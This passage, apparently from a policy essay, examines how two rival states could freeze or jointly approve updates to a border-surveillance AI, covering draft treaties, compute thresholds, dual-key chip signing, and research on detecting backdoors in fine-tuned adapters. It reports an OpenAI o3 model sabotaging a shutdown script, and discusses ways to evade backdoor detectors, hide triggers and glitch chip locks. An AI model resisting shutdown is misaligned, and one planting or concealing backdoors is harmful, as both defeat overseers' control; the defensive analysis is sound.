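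State B's search gets even easier if its inspectors can read the weights. Suppose State B wants to disguise an armed drone as a surveillance drone, and the model receives each drone as a list of 8,192 numbers. An inspector who can only submit inputs has to change one number at a time to see which changes push the model towards the wrong answer. Each small step in the search then takes 8,193 runs. An inspector with the weights can work backwards through the network's arithmetic, as developers do in training, and get all 8,192 effects in one pass that takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

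Seeing inside the model helps attackers even without this shortcut. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against game-playing programs and language models. Attackers that could observe the target's internal state were stronger than those that couldn't, both at the start and at the end of training.

State A could keep the weights in a sealed room and limit the number of tests, but every such limit also makes it harder for State B to find dangerous behaviour, and the inspectors will still remember what they saw. An update channel also leaks information, because a proposed repair can show the reviewer where the old model is weak.

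The Go attackers had unlimited practice, which State B wouldn't have if no copy left the room. If it obtained a copy, it could practise in secret for years without breaking the freeze, and the audits wouldn't detect it.

### Who would pay?

If both states freeze their border models on the same day, neither falls behind the other's declared system, but both fall behind everyone outside the agreement. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best freely available models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models overall by a year or less. A smuggling gang could therefore soon have a model as capable as the one the states use to detect smuggling.

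A frozen model also falls further behind any hidden project over time, so a state has much more to gain from secretly replacing it in the third year of a freeze than in the first month. A penalty large enough to deter cheating at the start may therefore be too small later, unless the states raise it or let the freeze expire.

A freeze may not burden the two sides equally. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, estimates that the United States leads China in AI by perhaps eight months. Epoch AI's index gives a similar figure for the spring of 2026, when the Chinese model GLM-5.1 reached GPT-5's level eight months after GPT-5 came out. The gap looked smaller by July, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 157.3, a little over four months after a US model first passed that score, though the margins of error are wide. Ordinary users may hardly notice the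 difference. The ratings in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* imply that people comparing answers in March 2026 would have preferred the top US model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time.

A freeze on both sides would preserve whatever gap existed on the day it began. That would help the follower if the gap had been widening, and the leader if it had been narrowing. Neither side can be sure whether the freeze would help or hurt it.

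Critics of AI agreements think the leader would lose more than its rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants limits because it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* adds two historical cases. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until Japan withdrew in 1934. The other powers then found they had planned their navies around limits Japan no longer respected. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

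The naval example applies only weakly to the border. The treaty stopped its members from building ships, whereas a freeze lets State A train a successor and keep it in a laboratory, ready to install within days if State B walked out. The Soviet example is more worrying, because State B could run an undeclared model in another building, beyond the audits. If State A's press and courts would expose such a project and State B's would not, the freeze would restrict State A more than State B.

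In the discussion below the critique, a contributor to the AI Futures Project's plan accepts part of this argument, replying that the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal. The contributor thinks this makes a deal more likely, while Dodge and Hochberg see it as a reason for the United States to refuse. The critic doubts that China expects to fall behind. If China doesn't, it may not want a deal either.

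The leader's best reason to accept a freeze is therefore that racing also has drawbacks. If both states replace their border models every few months and improve at the same pace, neither gains on the other, and each faces a model that its own inspectors have never tested. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible, but their article also describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged, in 79 of 100 runs, a script meant to shut it down. It still got around the script in seven runs when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. If State B rushed a model with a similar fault onto the border, State A's eight-month lead would not protect its patrols.

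## How would a jointly approved update get from proposal to use?

Under a freeze, State A's model keeps misidentifying the new drone until the agreement ends or the states replace the model. An update channel lets State A propose a repair, but the two states then need a procedure for turning a folder of labelled recordings into an approved update in use at the border. No published proposal covers the whole procedure. The closest are two draft treaties on superintelligence, several proposals for verifying computation, and a design for AI chips that accept new rules only if several governments have signed them.

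The steps below combine this material. The details of steps marked with an asterisk are reconstructed, because no proposal describes those steps for a model update.

1. State A commits to the old checkpoint. Both states hash the file and confirm that it is the one they inspected.
2. State A declares what the update is for and what it should leave unchanged.*
3. State A discloses the agreed material in the sealed room, such as the training data and code, and later the new weights.
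4. Inspectors from both states review the plan, and State A starts training only when both approve.
5. State A trains the update, and both states test the old and new versions on the same incidents.
6. Each state signs the hash of the version they tested.
7. State A installs that version at an agreed hour, while its officers run the border without the model.*
8. Audits confirm that answers given after that hour come from the new version.
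9. State A keeps the old version ready in case the new one misbehaves.*

The same hashes and audits would enforce a freeze. The review and some of the testing come from the draft treaties, which apply them to training runs rather than to putting a model into service. The joint signature comes from the chip design, which uses it to approve changes to the chip's software and rules.

Reviewers can test the result against the declaration. State A might write that errors on the new drone should fall from 60% to below 5%, that errors on older drones should stay near 2%, and that the model's treatment of supply convoys should not change. Scher and Thiergart describe a larger version of this document, a *safety case*, in which a developer argues to an international body that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The body then approves or rejects the argument. A safety case applies to a particular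 use, so approval for use at the border would not let State A use the model to plan air strikes.

The test results also need a common format. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a worked record of a fine-tune that cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. The record links the drop to a change in layer 22. Intervening on that layer brought the rate back up to 22.6%, so the layer accounts for much but not all of the drop. The record also lists what nobody had checked, including when during training the shift began. State B's reviewers could use such a list to decide where to look first.

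While the old and new versions are both allowed, State A could send each request to whichever model gives the answer it prefers and still pass every audit. State A should therefore have to announce each switch before it takes effect, so that only one version is valid at any time.

### What State A could disclose

State B's reviewers could ask for the new weights, the data, the training method or some combination. The file sizes come from the earlier example of a model with 21.5 billion weights and an adapter of rank 16.

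| State A discloses | State B can check | State A gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight delta (43 gigabytes) | exactly which weights the new model will have | the new model, to anyone who holds the old one, and clues to the training data |
| Low-rank adapter (168 megabytes) | the same, and that the change to each matrix has rank 16 or less | the same, in a file that is easier to smuggle out |
| Dataset | which examples State A used and how it labelled them | what its sensors can see and what its model gets wrong |
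| Training recipe (code and settings) | how State A trained the model, and, with the data and old weights, whether a rerun gives the same result | its training methods |

All of these checks have gaps. Weights are hard to interpret, ordinary-looking training data can cause unwanted behaviour, and a training run can be hard to reproduce exactly.

If State A discloses the adapter instead of the full delta, it hides nothing, because State B can multiply the adapter's two thin matrices to get the delta. Neither file is much use for running the model without the old weights, which State B inspected but never owned. But if State B's spies have stolen a copy of the old model, State B can use either file to produce the new one.

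Old and new weights together also reveal something about the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used them to select public documents that could stand in for the hidden data. On a news classification task, a model trained on their selection reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and an expert benchmark of 88%. *WARP* (2026) describes a way to estimate the mix of subjects in the training data if the investigator can sample from the same source. State B might therefore learn what kinds of recordings State A had used, though neither method would reconstruct the secret footage itself.

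Several updates together may give away more than one. If State A built its border model by fitting adapters to a more valuable general model, each border version has the form

W′ᵢ = W + BᵢAᵢ

where W belongs to the general model and each BᵢAᵢ has low rank. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) shows how an attacker with several such versions can look for the one W that they have in common. State A may think it is showing State B only its border models while it gradually reveals the general model behind them.

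A training recipe is hard to approve because training involves random choices, so the same recipe can produce a different model each time. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes publishing a recipe card with an upper bound on how often the recipe fails, which an auditor can test with a few runs. Suppose the bound is 5% for producing a model that mistakes a convoy for an attack, and State B runs the recipe five times. If the bound is correct, the chance of three or more such failures is at most about 0.1%.

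But the specific model used at the border must be good, and even with a recipe that rarely fails, State A could train a hundred versions and submit the worst. If State B approves a recipe, it should therefore also fix the random choices in advance or test the finished weights. Rerunning the training to check it takes less work if State A hashes intermediate results as it trains, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes, because State B can then recompute only selected parts.

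The dataset is probably the most sensitive item for State A, since the recordings show how far and how clearly its cameras can see. State B could help by supplying recordings of its own drone, but State A would then have to worry that State B had left out or altered material, for instance to make an armed drone look like the surveillance model.

The safest arrangement for a military system is probably to show reviewers the dataset, the recipe and the new weights inside the sealed room, and let them take home only hashes and an agreed summary of the tests. Reviewers need the weights to check what State A will install and how it behaves, and the dataset and recipe to trace where the new behaviour came from.

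### MIRI's two draft treaties

The closest thing to treaty text on updates is in two agreements that MIRI drafted in 2025 to prevent the creation of superintelligence. The first is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revised it in November. Both texts count fine-tuning as training and measure it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a run.

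| | First 2025 draft | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | forbids | forbids |
| Permitted runs above 10²² FLOP | the developer's state reports the run beforehand | the same, and US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| No answer from the reviewers | counts as approval after 30 days, unless they ask for more time | training can't start |
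| Small changes to the procedure during a run | reviewers approve a set in advance | reviewers approve a set in advance |
| Who sees the details of a declared run | the treaty's agency, unless it finds a violation | the technical body, the United States and China |
| Runs below 10²² FLOP | no report or approval | no report or approval |

The drafts' reporting rule covers runs between 10²² FLOP and the limit, which is 10²⁴ for new models trained from scratch and 10²³ for models that existed before the agreement, like State A's.

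In the first draft, the country planning a run hands over its code and an estimate of the run's FLOP, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. A council of 15 states oversees the agency and decides most questions by majority vote. The November version puts the United States and China in charge, requires them to agree on every new decision, and gives each a veto over the technical body. Their inspectors work at the training site, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and may not remove data or storage devices. They can refuse a run or demand changes.

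Article XIII of the November version lets the technical body test models trained within the limits. The body's own officials run the tests. Other countries may get a summary, but they can't access the model unless its owner agrees. The results help the body decide whether the treaty's limits are still right, not whether a particular model may go into service.

State B needs more than this because it has to rely on one particular model, and someone else's summary is a poor substitute for testing that model on its own convoy incidents. The inspectors also give their written approval before training, when nobody can test the result yet. A border agreement could use the same kind of review, but it would need a second decision once the new weights exist.

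### Why FLOP is the wrong measure for a fine-tune

State A's drone update wouldn't even reach MIRI's reporting threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Suppose State A has 5,000 recordings, turns each into 2,000 tokens, and goes through the whole set three times. That makes 30 million tokens, and the training takes about

6 × 21.5 billion × 30 million ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

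Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would take about a week to complete a run of 10²² FLOP. The drone update needs about 1/2,600 as much compute, so at the same speed it would take about four minutes.

The count also stays the same whatever the model learns from the recordings. If State A relabelled 200 recordings of supply convoys as attacks, the training would take exactly as many operations as before. State B can therefore use the count to confirm that a run was small, but not to find out whether it was harmless, which is what it wants to know.

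Thresholds make more sense for MIRI's purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report that fine-tuning usually does little for a model's general abilities. They found that it raised general performance by about 2% when it used 14.4% as much computing as the original training, and they recommend counting it towards legal thresholds when it exceeds 15%. But they also show that models improved greatly at narrow tasks, such as mathematics, after fine-tuning that used less than 10%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives less than 1% as typical for fine-tuning. If State A's original model trained on two trillion tokens, the drone update would add 0.0015% to the original training.

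California's legislature set an even higher threshold in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. A fine-tuned version of a large model would have been regulated as a new model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The drone update is nearly eight million times smaller. In the European Union, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, the rule doesn't cover the computing a model uses when it runs. A better scaffold would therefore add nothing to State A's count, however much it changed the model's verdicts.

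Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so they limit FLOP instead, which a state can measure in advance. For the border system, State A can finish the fine-tune in a laboratory and let both sides test it before anyone relies on it. The states can also set the FLOP threshold at zero, so that any change to the approved hash can trigger a review. A worldwide rule that covered every four-minute training run would be unworkable, but the states need to cover only one system.

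### An update that needs two keys

State A and State B could each approve the tested file with a digital signature. Each state keeps a private key secret and gives the other a matching public key. State B uses its private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with State B's public key can check the signature, but nobody without the private key can forge it. If State A alters the file afterwards, both states' signatures will fail when checked against it.

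A program on State A's servers could check both signatures before loading a model, but State A could remove the program. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way to prevent this. A small processor next to the AI chip checks what the chip may run, and a sealed enclosure can permanently disable the chip if someone tampers with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that accept changes to their rules and firmware (built-in software) only if every state in a chosen group has signed them. The paper doesn't describe signing individual updates to a model's weights, but the two border states could sign a rule that allows the chips to run only a file with the approved hash.

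In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each update expires after a set time, such as three months. The chips then lock down unless the states have signed a new update or a majority of them has extended the old one. The extension is meant to stop one state from using the threat of a lockdown to pressure all the others. But with only two states, a majority is both of them, so State B could shut down State A's border model by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a single state extend an update. This would suit the border better because State A could keep running a model that State B has already inspected. A deadlock would then freeze the model instead of shutting it down.

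Chip rules and models also differ in whether a state may need to go back to an old version. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes rollback protection in which the device stores a version number and rejects anything older. This prevents a state from returning to weaker rules, but it would also prevent State A from reinstalling the old model if the new one started misreading every drone. When the states sign the update, they could also re-sign the old model under a version number higher than the update's and keep that copy in reserve.

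These chip locks are not ready for use between two hostile states. Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker can make a chip accept unsigned firmware by disturbing its voltage while it checks a signature. Citing an earlier estimate, Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chip controls that could deter capable states from cheating covertly. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor and that the device should lock if the processors' outputs differ, but both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

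The signatures would be useful even without a lock. If both states sign a list of permitted hashes and keep copies, neither can later deny having approved a version on it, and auditors can check the models running on the border against the list. Without a working lock, State A could still load an unsigned model, but it would risk getting caught.

### Who decides, and by when?

Because an update needs both states' signatures, either state can veto it. Aarne and Petrie note that if every state must agree to a new restriction, the state most willing to take risks determines how strict the rules are. An update to the border model is a new permission, so the more cautious state decides. This protects State B from a change it hasn't understood, but State A's old model keeps raising false alarms until State B agrees. A state can also abuse its veto by blocking the other's updates while secretly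 updating its own model.

Approval by silence puts more pressure on the reviewer. Under the draft from If Anyone Builds It, a state could start its training run if the agency hadn't answered within 30 days. The rule keeps a proposal from being forgotten, but it does little against deliberate delay, because the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes and the state can only appeal to the agency's director or council. The rule is also dangerous on a border. If State B's reviewers were ill or overworked, a model they had never tested could start sending orders to patrols. Instead, State B could be required to explain a missed deadline at a higher political level while the old version stays in use.

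A neutral arbiter could break deadlocks, but the United States and the Soviet Union did without one when they limited their nuclear missiles. As Scher and colleagues note, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the START treaties left verification to the parties themselves. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every departing truck for a banned missile. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, does rely on an outside body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor declared nuclear facilities. But reviewers of an AI update also have to judge whether an unfamiliar change is safe, so the states may be even less willing to leave that decision to someone else.

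If the two states and a third-party arbiter each hold a key and any two keys are enough to install an update, State A and the arbiter can install a model over State B's objections. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a decision alone. State B might still let an arbiter settle narrow factual disputes, such as whether the new version met the error rates in State A's declaration.

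Emergencies are the hardest case for a veto, such as when State A discovers that a certain pattern of radar noise makes its model report an attack. Scher and colleagues allow emergency action in two other situations. A country normally has to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving AI chips, but in an emergency it can move them first and have the technical body check afterwards. The body's director can also change the treaty's FLOP limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it.

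A similar rule for the border would let State A install its repair on Friday, provided it informed State B at once and removed the repair after 30 days if State B hadn't signed it. But State B would face an uninspected model for up to a month, and State A could declare an emergency while it was preparing an attack.

Petrie and Aarne note that different kinds of update can require different approvals. A safer rule might therefore let State A switch off its model or return to an older approved version with its own key alone, but always require both states' keys for new weights. If every approved version had the radar fault, State A's officers would have to run the border without the model until State B had reviewed the repair.

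## What can reviewers learn from the change in the weights?

Suppose State A has trained its drone update. State B's reviewers sit in the sealed room with the old weights, the new weights and the adapter that turns the old into the new. Before State B signs the new hash, they need to find out whether the update does what State A declared, and whether it does anything else.

Inspecthe change should be easier than the original inspection, because the reviewers can compare the new version with one they already trust. If the new version reports an attack when shown a convoy that the old version recognised, and nothing else in the system has changed, the cause must be the adapter. The adapter is also small and separate, so the reviewers can switch it off, or switch it on in one layer at a time, and see which verdicts change.

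But reviewers who examine only the change are relying on the earlier inspection of the original model. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If State A planted one in the original model and the inspectors missed it, the adapter may contain no trace of it.

In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) looked for backdoors in image classifiers without an earlier version to compare them with. For each answer a classifier could give, they trained a small test adapter towards that answer and measured how far the weights had to move. A short move suggested the model already had a shortcut to the answer. They did this in two ways on 89 backdoored models. For about 70% of them, both measurements pointed to the same answer, and it was the attacker's target 98% of the time. For the rest, a shortlist of about two answers included the target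 only 63% of the time. The border model also chooses among a few verdicts, so State B could try something similar during the original inspection, but it should expect to miss some backdoors.

### Reducing an adapter to 20 numbers

One way to judge an adapter is to study its numbers without running the model. The weight delta from a rank-16 adapter is a sum of 16 simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₁₆u₁₆v₁₆ᵀ

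Each term responds to one pattern v in the numbers entering the layer and adds one pattern u to the numbers leaving it. The *singular value* σ is the term's strength. If all 16 terms are equally strong, each has 6.25% of the total strength. If one is 30 times as strong as each of the others, it has 67% of the total.

A backdoor is often a simple rule (when the trigger appears, give this answer), so it may show up as a few unusually strong terms. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on this idea. They took four matrices from one layer of the network and calculated five statistics for each:

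- the strength of the strongest term
- the overall size of the delta
- the strongest term's share of the total strength
- how evenly the strength is spread over the terms
- how extreme the largest entries in the delta are

That gives 20 numbers per adapter. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It classified all 100 correctly for each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

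The detector caught all 50 poisoned adapters in the test, but by the 3/n rule it could still miss about 6% of similar ones. Those 50 also used the same two types of trigger as the poisoned adapters in the calibration set. Above all, the researchers assumed that the poisoners did not know about the detector. They acknowledge that an informed attacker could try to spread the malicious change more evenly, though this might make the backdoor less reliable. Nobody has measured how well the detector would work against such an attack. State A would certainly know about the detector, because the two states have to agree on how they will review updates.

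Even without an informed attacker, this kind of detector can fail when the model changes. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) used a related statistic, how much the size of the delta varies from one matrix to another. He scored it by AUC, the chance that a random poisoned adapter looks more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

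| Base model | AUC of the same weight statistic |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 1.00 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 0.65 |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 0.56 |

On the larger Qwen model, the training run's random starting values affected the statistic more than the poison did. On the Llama model, other statistics worked perfectly, but a reviewer wouldn't have known in advance which ones to use. A cut-off calibrated on rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32.

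State B would therefore have to calibrate its detector on State A's model, with adapters of the rank State A plans to use. If each practice adapter took four minutes to train, like the drone update, training 500 of them would take about 33 hours on 16 chips. That much computing is feasible, but State A would have to let its rival train 100 backdoored versions of its border model.

### Watching for the requests that set it off

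In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the same mathematics to monitor a model in service. They take the 20 strongest output patterns, the u's, from each of two matrices in every layer. They record how closely the model's internal numbers line up with each pattern as ordinary requests come in, and flag any request whose values fall outside the range seen so far. They can do this without knowing the trigger or having the training data.

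The tests covered nine combinations of training method and trigger. In eight, the detection method flagged 93% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts and less than 1% of responses to ordinary prompts. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of responses to triggered prompts, probably because the trigger words also appeared in ordinary traffic. Detection was much better in a rerun with different trigger words.

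Access to the weights greatly improved detection. On five models with backdoors planted during reinforcement learning, the method caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A method that saw only the models' outputs caught between 0.3% and 32% at a similar rate of false alarms.

At 20,000 requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would mean 100 alarms a day. The rate should fall as the monitor sees more traffic. If it follows t patterns and has already seen n ordinary requests, the chance of a false alarm on the next one is at most about

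2t / n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 patterns to follow, so it would take 256,000 requests, or about 13 days, to guarantee a rate below 1%. This assumes ordinary traffic stays the same. If State B bought another new drone, the alarms would probably start again.

The monitor helps State A more than State B. If State B supplied the drone recordings and tampered with them, State A could run the monitor on its own servers and stop a triggered request before it reached a patrol. But if State A planted the backdoor itself, it could ignore the alarm and leave it out of the records. A random audit probably wouldn't expose this.

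State B can't determine from the monitor whether to sign, either. Zhong and Raghunathan also used the monitor to explore models without a particular threat in mind, and note that it can't find a backdoor unless a triggered example appears in the traffic.

### Comparing the two models from the inside

Reviewers can also run both versions on the same input and compare their *activations*, the numbers each layer passes on to the next. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed pairs of models 10,000 passages of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the old activations from the new ones and averaged the results:

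δ = average of (new activations − old activations)

They then translated δ into words. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high", even though the web text had nothing to do with finance. Adding an amplified δ to the model's activations as it generated text made the output resemble the training data.

To test how useful this was, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained for. The agent could also ask both versions five questions. It identified the broad aim for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation results. For finer details, the success rates were 30% and 1%, respectively.

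This would give State B a good check on State A's declaration. If the words were about drones and silhouettes, the update would appear to match what State A promised, but if they were about trucks and convoys, the reviewers would have reason to question the declaration.

The trace is easy to lose. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened it sharply. When half of the texts were unrelated, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for finding the broad topic. State A might mix its data honestly, to stop the model from forgetting older drones, so a missing trace would prove nothing. The states could require unmixed training to preserve the trace, but the model might then get worse at its earlier tasks.

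The averaging could also hide a small second aim. If 200 of the 5,000 recordings trained the model to treat convoys as attacks, the other 4,800 would probably account for most of δ.

The reviewers may not need State A's recordings to see an effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the shifts in activations on training prompts with those on separate test questions and found moderate to high similarity. The model's activations before fine-tuning could also predict how well the updated model would behave on individual questions. If that holds for the border model, State B could use the old version to choose where to test the new one most thoroughly.

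### Running the same tests twice

The most direct way to compare the old and new models is to test both on the same incidents. This reveals a small change much more reliably than testing them on separate samples. Suppose the old model is wrong on 2.0% of incidents and the new one on 2.4%. With 10,000 separate incidents for each, the difference of 0.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 0.41 points, so it could be chance. Now suppose both are tested on the same 10,000 incidents, and the update makes 50 correct verdicts wrong and corrects 10 wrong ones. The difference is still 0.4 points, but the margin shrinks to about 0.15 because the two models give the same verdict on nearly every incident. Reviewers also need to study only the 60 changed verdicts, not all 10,000.

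The states should agree beforehand on how to score the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research in which measured rates of misbehaviour shifted substantially when researchers scored the same outputs with different judges or thresholds. Its own benchmark pairs each harmful fine-tune with a harmless control, and checks whether the model has become malicious or merely less competent. State B's reviewers could likewise train a control adapter on recordings that both sides trust and compare it with State A's adapter.

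A well-known test can miss a harmful change if it measures the wrong behavior. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice, and it began giving harmful answers to harmless questions. The change barely showed up on a standard benchmark of harmful requests, because the benchmark measured whether the model would help with something dangerous. State B could make the same mistake if it tested the model only on drone incidents and never checked how it drafts a message to the other capital.

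Backdoors are harder to find this way. Lelle added many short phrases to test inputs and looked for any that changed the verdicts. This separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly when some of the phrases shared words with the trigger, and caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters without a false alarm when none did. Unlike the weight statistic, the detector's cut-off also worked on a larger model and a different model family without recalibration. But with another trigger, made of common English words, one of the detector's two measures failed completely when the test phrases didn't resemble the trigger. A trigger on the border could be a pattern in radar noise or the spacing of vehicles in a convoy, and State B has no list of candidates to try.

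Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this ability increases predictably with the size of openly available models. Comparing the old and new versions does not protect against this, because both could behave well whenever they detected a test.

The best test material is probably the border system's past requests. State A has kept their plaintext, and the tap's hashes prove they are real. Both versions of the model could process a random sample in the sealed room, and only the number of changed verdicts would need to leave it. The states would have to replace old dates in the requests after checking the hashes, or the model might detect that an incident happened before its update. If 3,000 such requests produced no unexpected changes, State B could say with 95% confidence that the update affected fewer than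 0.1% of requests like these. The test still wouldn't reveal a trigger that nobody had used yet.

### How much can a small update do?

Allowing only very small updates, to make review easier, would give State B little protection. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about seven billion weights to solve school maths problems by changing only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Fixed random matrices spread those numbers across the network, so a tiny file could alter billions of weights.

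| Numbers trained | Reward for correct answers (reinforcement learning) | Imitation of worked answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get most of the benefit. The results cover only mathematics, and the researchers suspect that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly learned to use it, for example by writing longer solutions. If they are right, this is a problem for State B, because even a tiny update could switch on a dangerous ability that the old model already had.

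Ordinary adapters have ample capacity even at the lowest rank. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that rank-1 adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on maths problems. This is because each attempt teaches the model very little, roughly one bit for "right" or "wrong". With 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, that adds up to 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for a model with eight billion weights has about three million numbers to store them in.

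The same calculation gives an even larger gap for the drone update. If State A trains the model to choose one of four labels for each of 5,000 recordings, the labels contain at most 10,000 bits, while the rank-16 adapter has 84 million numbers. Any rank limit high enough for State A to train the drone update would also leave room for a rule about convoys.

Small adapters can also change behaviour far outside the subject they were trained on. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a single rank-1 adapter on a narrow set of harmful examples could make a model misbehave broadly. Rao and colleagues reproduced this in a model with 14 billion weights, but found the effect fragile and sensitive to surface features such as the length of the training answers. They also looked for a warning sign in the adapter's weights. The direction of the weight changes turned sharply at one point in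 training, but this did not coincide with the misbehaviour.

A larger update isn't always worse. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the same 32-billion-weight model on the same insecure code in two ways. With a low-rank adapter, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which could change every weight. But full fine-tuning also produced broad misbehaviour, in more than 20% of answers, when the training data was openly harmful medical advice. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tried ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misbehaviour at a rank of about 50. Most of these experiments used one family of models, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. Still, the results give State B no reason to treat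 a low rank as a safety limit.

The statistics from the 20-number detector support the same conclusion. Used alone, the two measures of the delta's size had average AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.65. Measures of its shape did better, in one case reaching 0.98.

A tiny update does offer one mathematical guarantee. Suppose State A can write the whole update in b bits, in a format fixed before training. Then, with 95% confidence, its true error rate on incidents like the n training incidents is no higher than the measured rate plus

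√((b × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

For a 26-byte update and 5,000 recordings, this margin is about 12 percentage points. For the 168-megabyte adapter, it is far above 100 points, so it is useless. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the 13-number method to get useful bounds of a similar kind, with updates as small as a single number. But State B can get a better margin, below 2 points for an update of any size, by testing the finished model on 5,000 fresh incidents. Both guarantees concern the average incident, but State B is more worried about rare ones.

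### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

Better tests might not be enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect. Their two main results make different assumptions about what the reviewer can see.

If the reviewer can only submit inputs and read outputs, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The trigger works like a digital signature, and finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the honest one would be as hard as forging one. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, as does most of modern computer security. The proof doesn't cover State B's reviewers in the sealed room, because they can read the weights and might spot the part of the network that checks the signature.

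The other result holds even if the reviewer sees all the weights and the training data. It covers much simpler models, in which training starts from a layer of random numbers and adjusts only what comes after it. A dishonest trainer can instead choose numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Telling them from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof rules out any general promise that reading the weights will reveal a backdoor, though it does not extend to a large model fine-tuned with an adapter.

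A trusted earlier checkpoint weakens this second attack, because State A can no longer choose the random numbers from which the whole model started. But it still chooses the random numbers for the adapter, where one of the two matrices usually starts at random values and the other at zero. The states could remove this choice by each contributing a secret random number and combining the two to set the starting values. That would block the method used in the proof, although State A might find another.

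The old checkpoint is less useful for finding a backdoor by comparison, because the new model is supposed to differ from it. State B would want to compare State A's update with an honest one, which it could make by repeating the training with the approved data and the agreed random numbers. If the weights matched exactly, State B would know that State A hadn't slipped in a backdoor during training, without having to search for one. The data or the old checkpoint could still contain a trap.

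A freeze doesn't solve this problem either, because it preserves any undetectable backdoor State A hid in the original model. But each update would create another opportunity to insert one, which a freeze prevents.

### When approved updates meet

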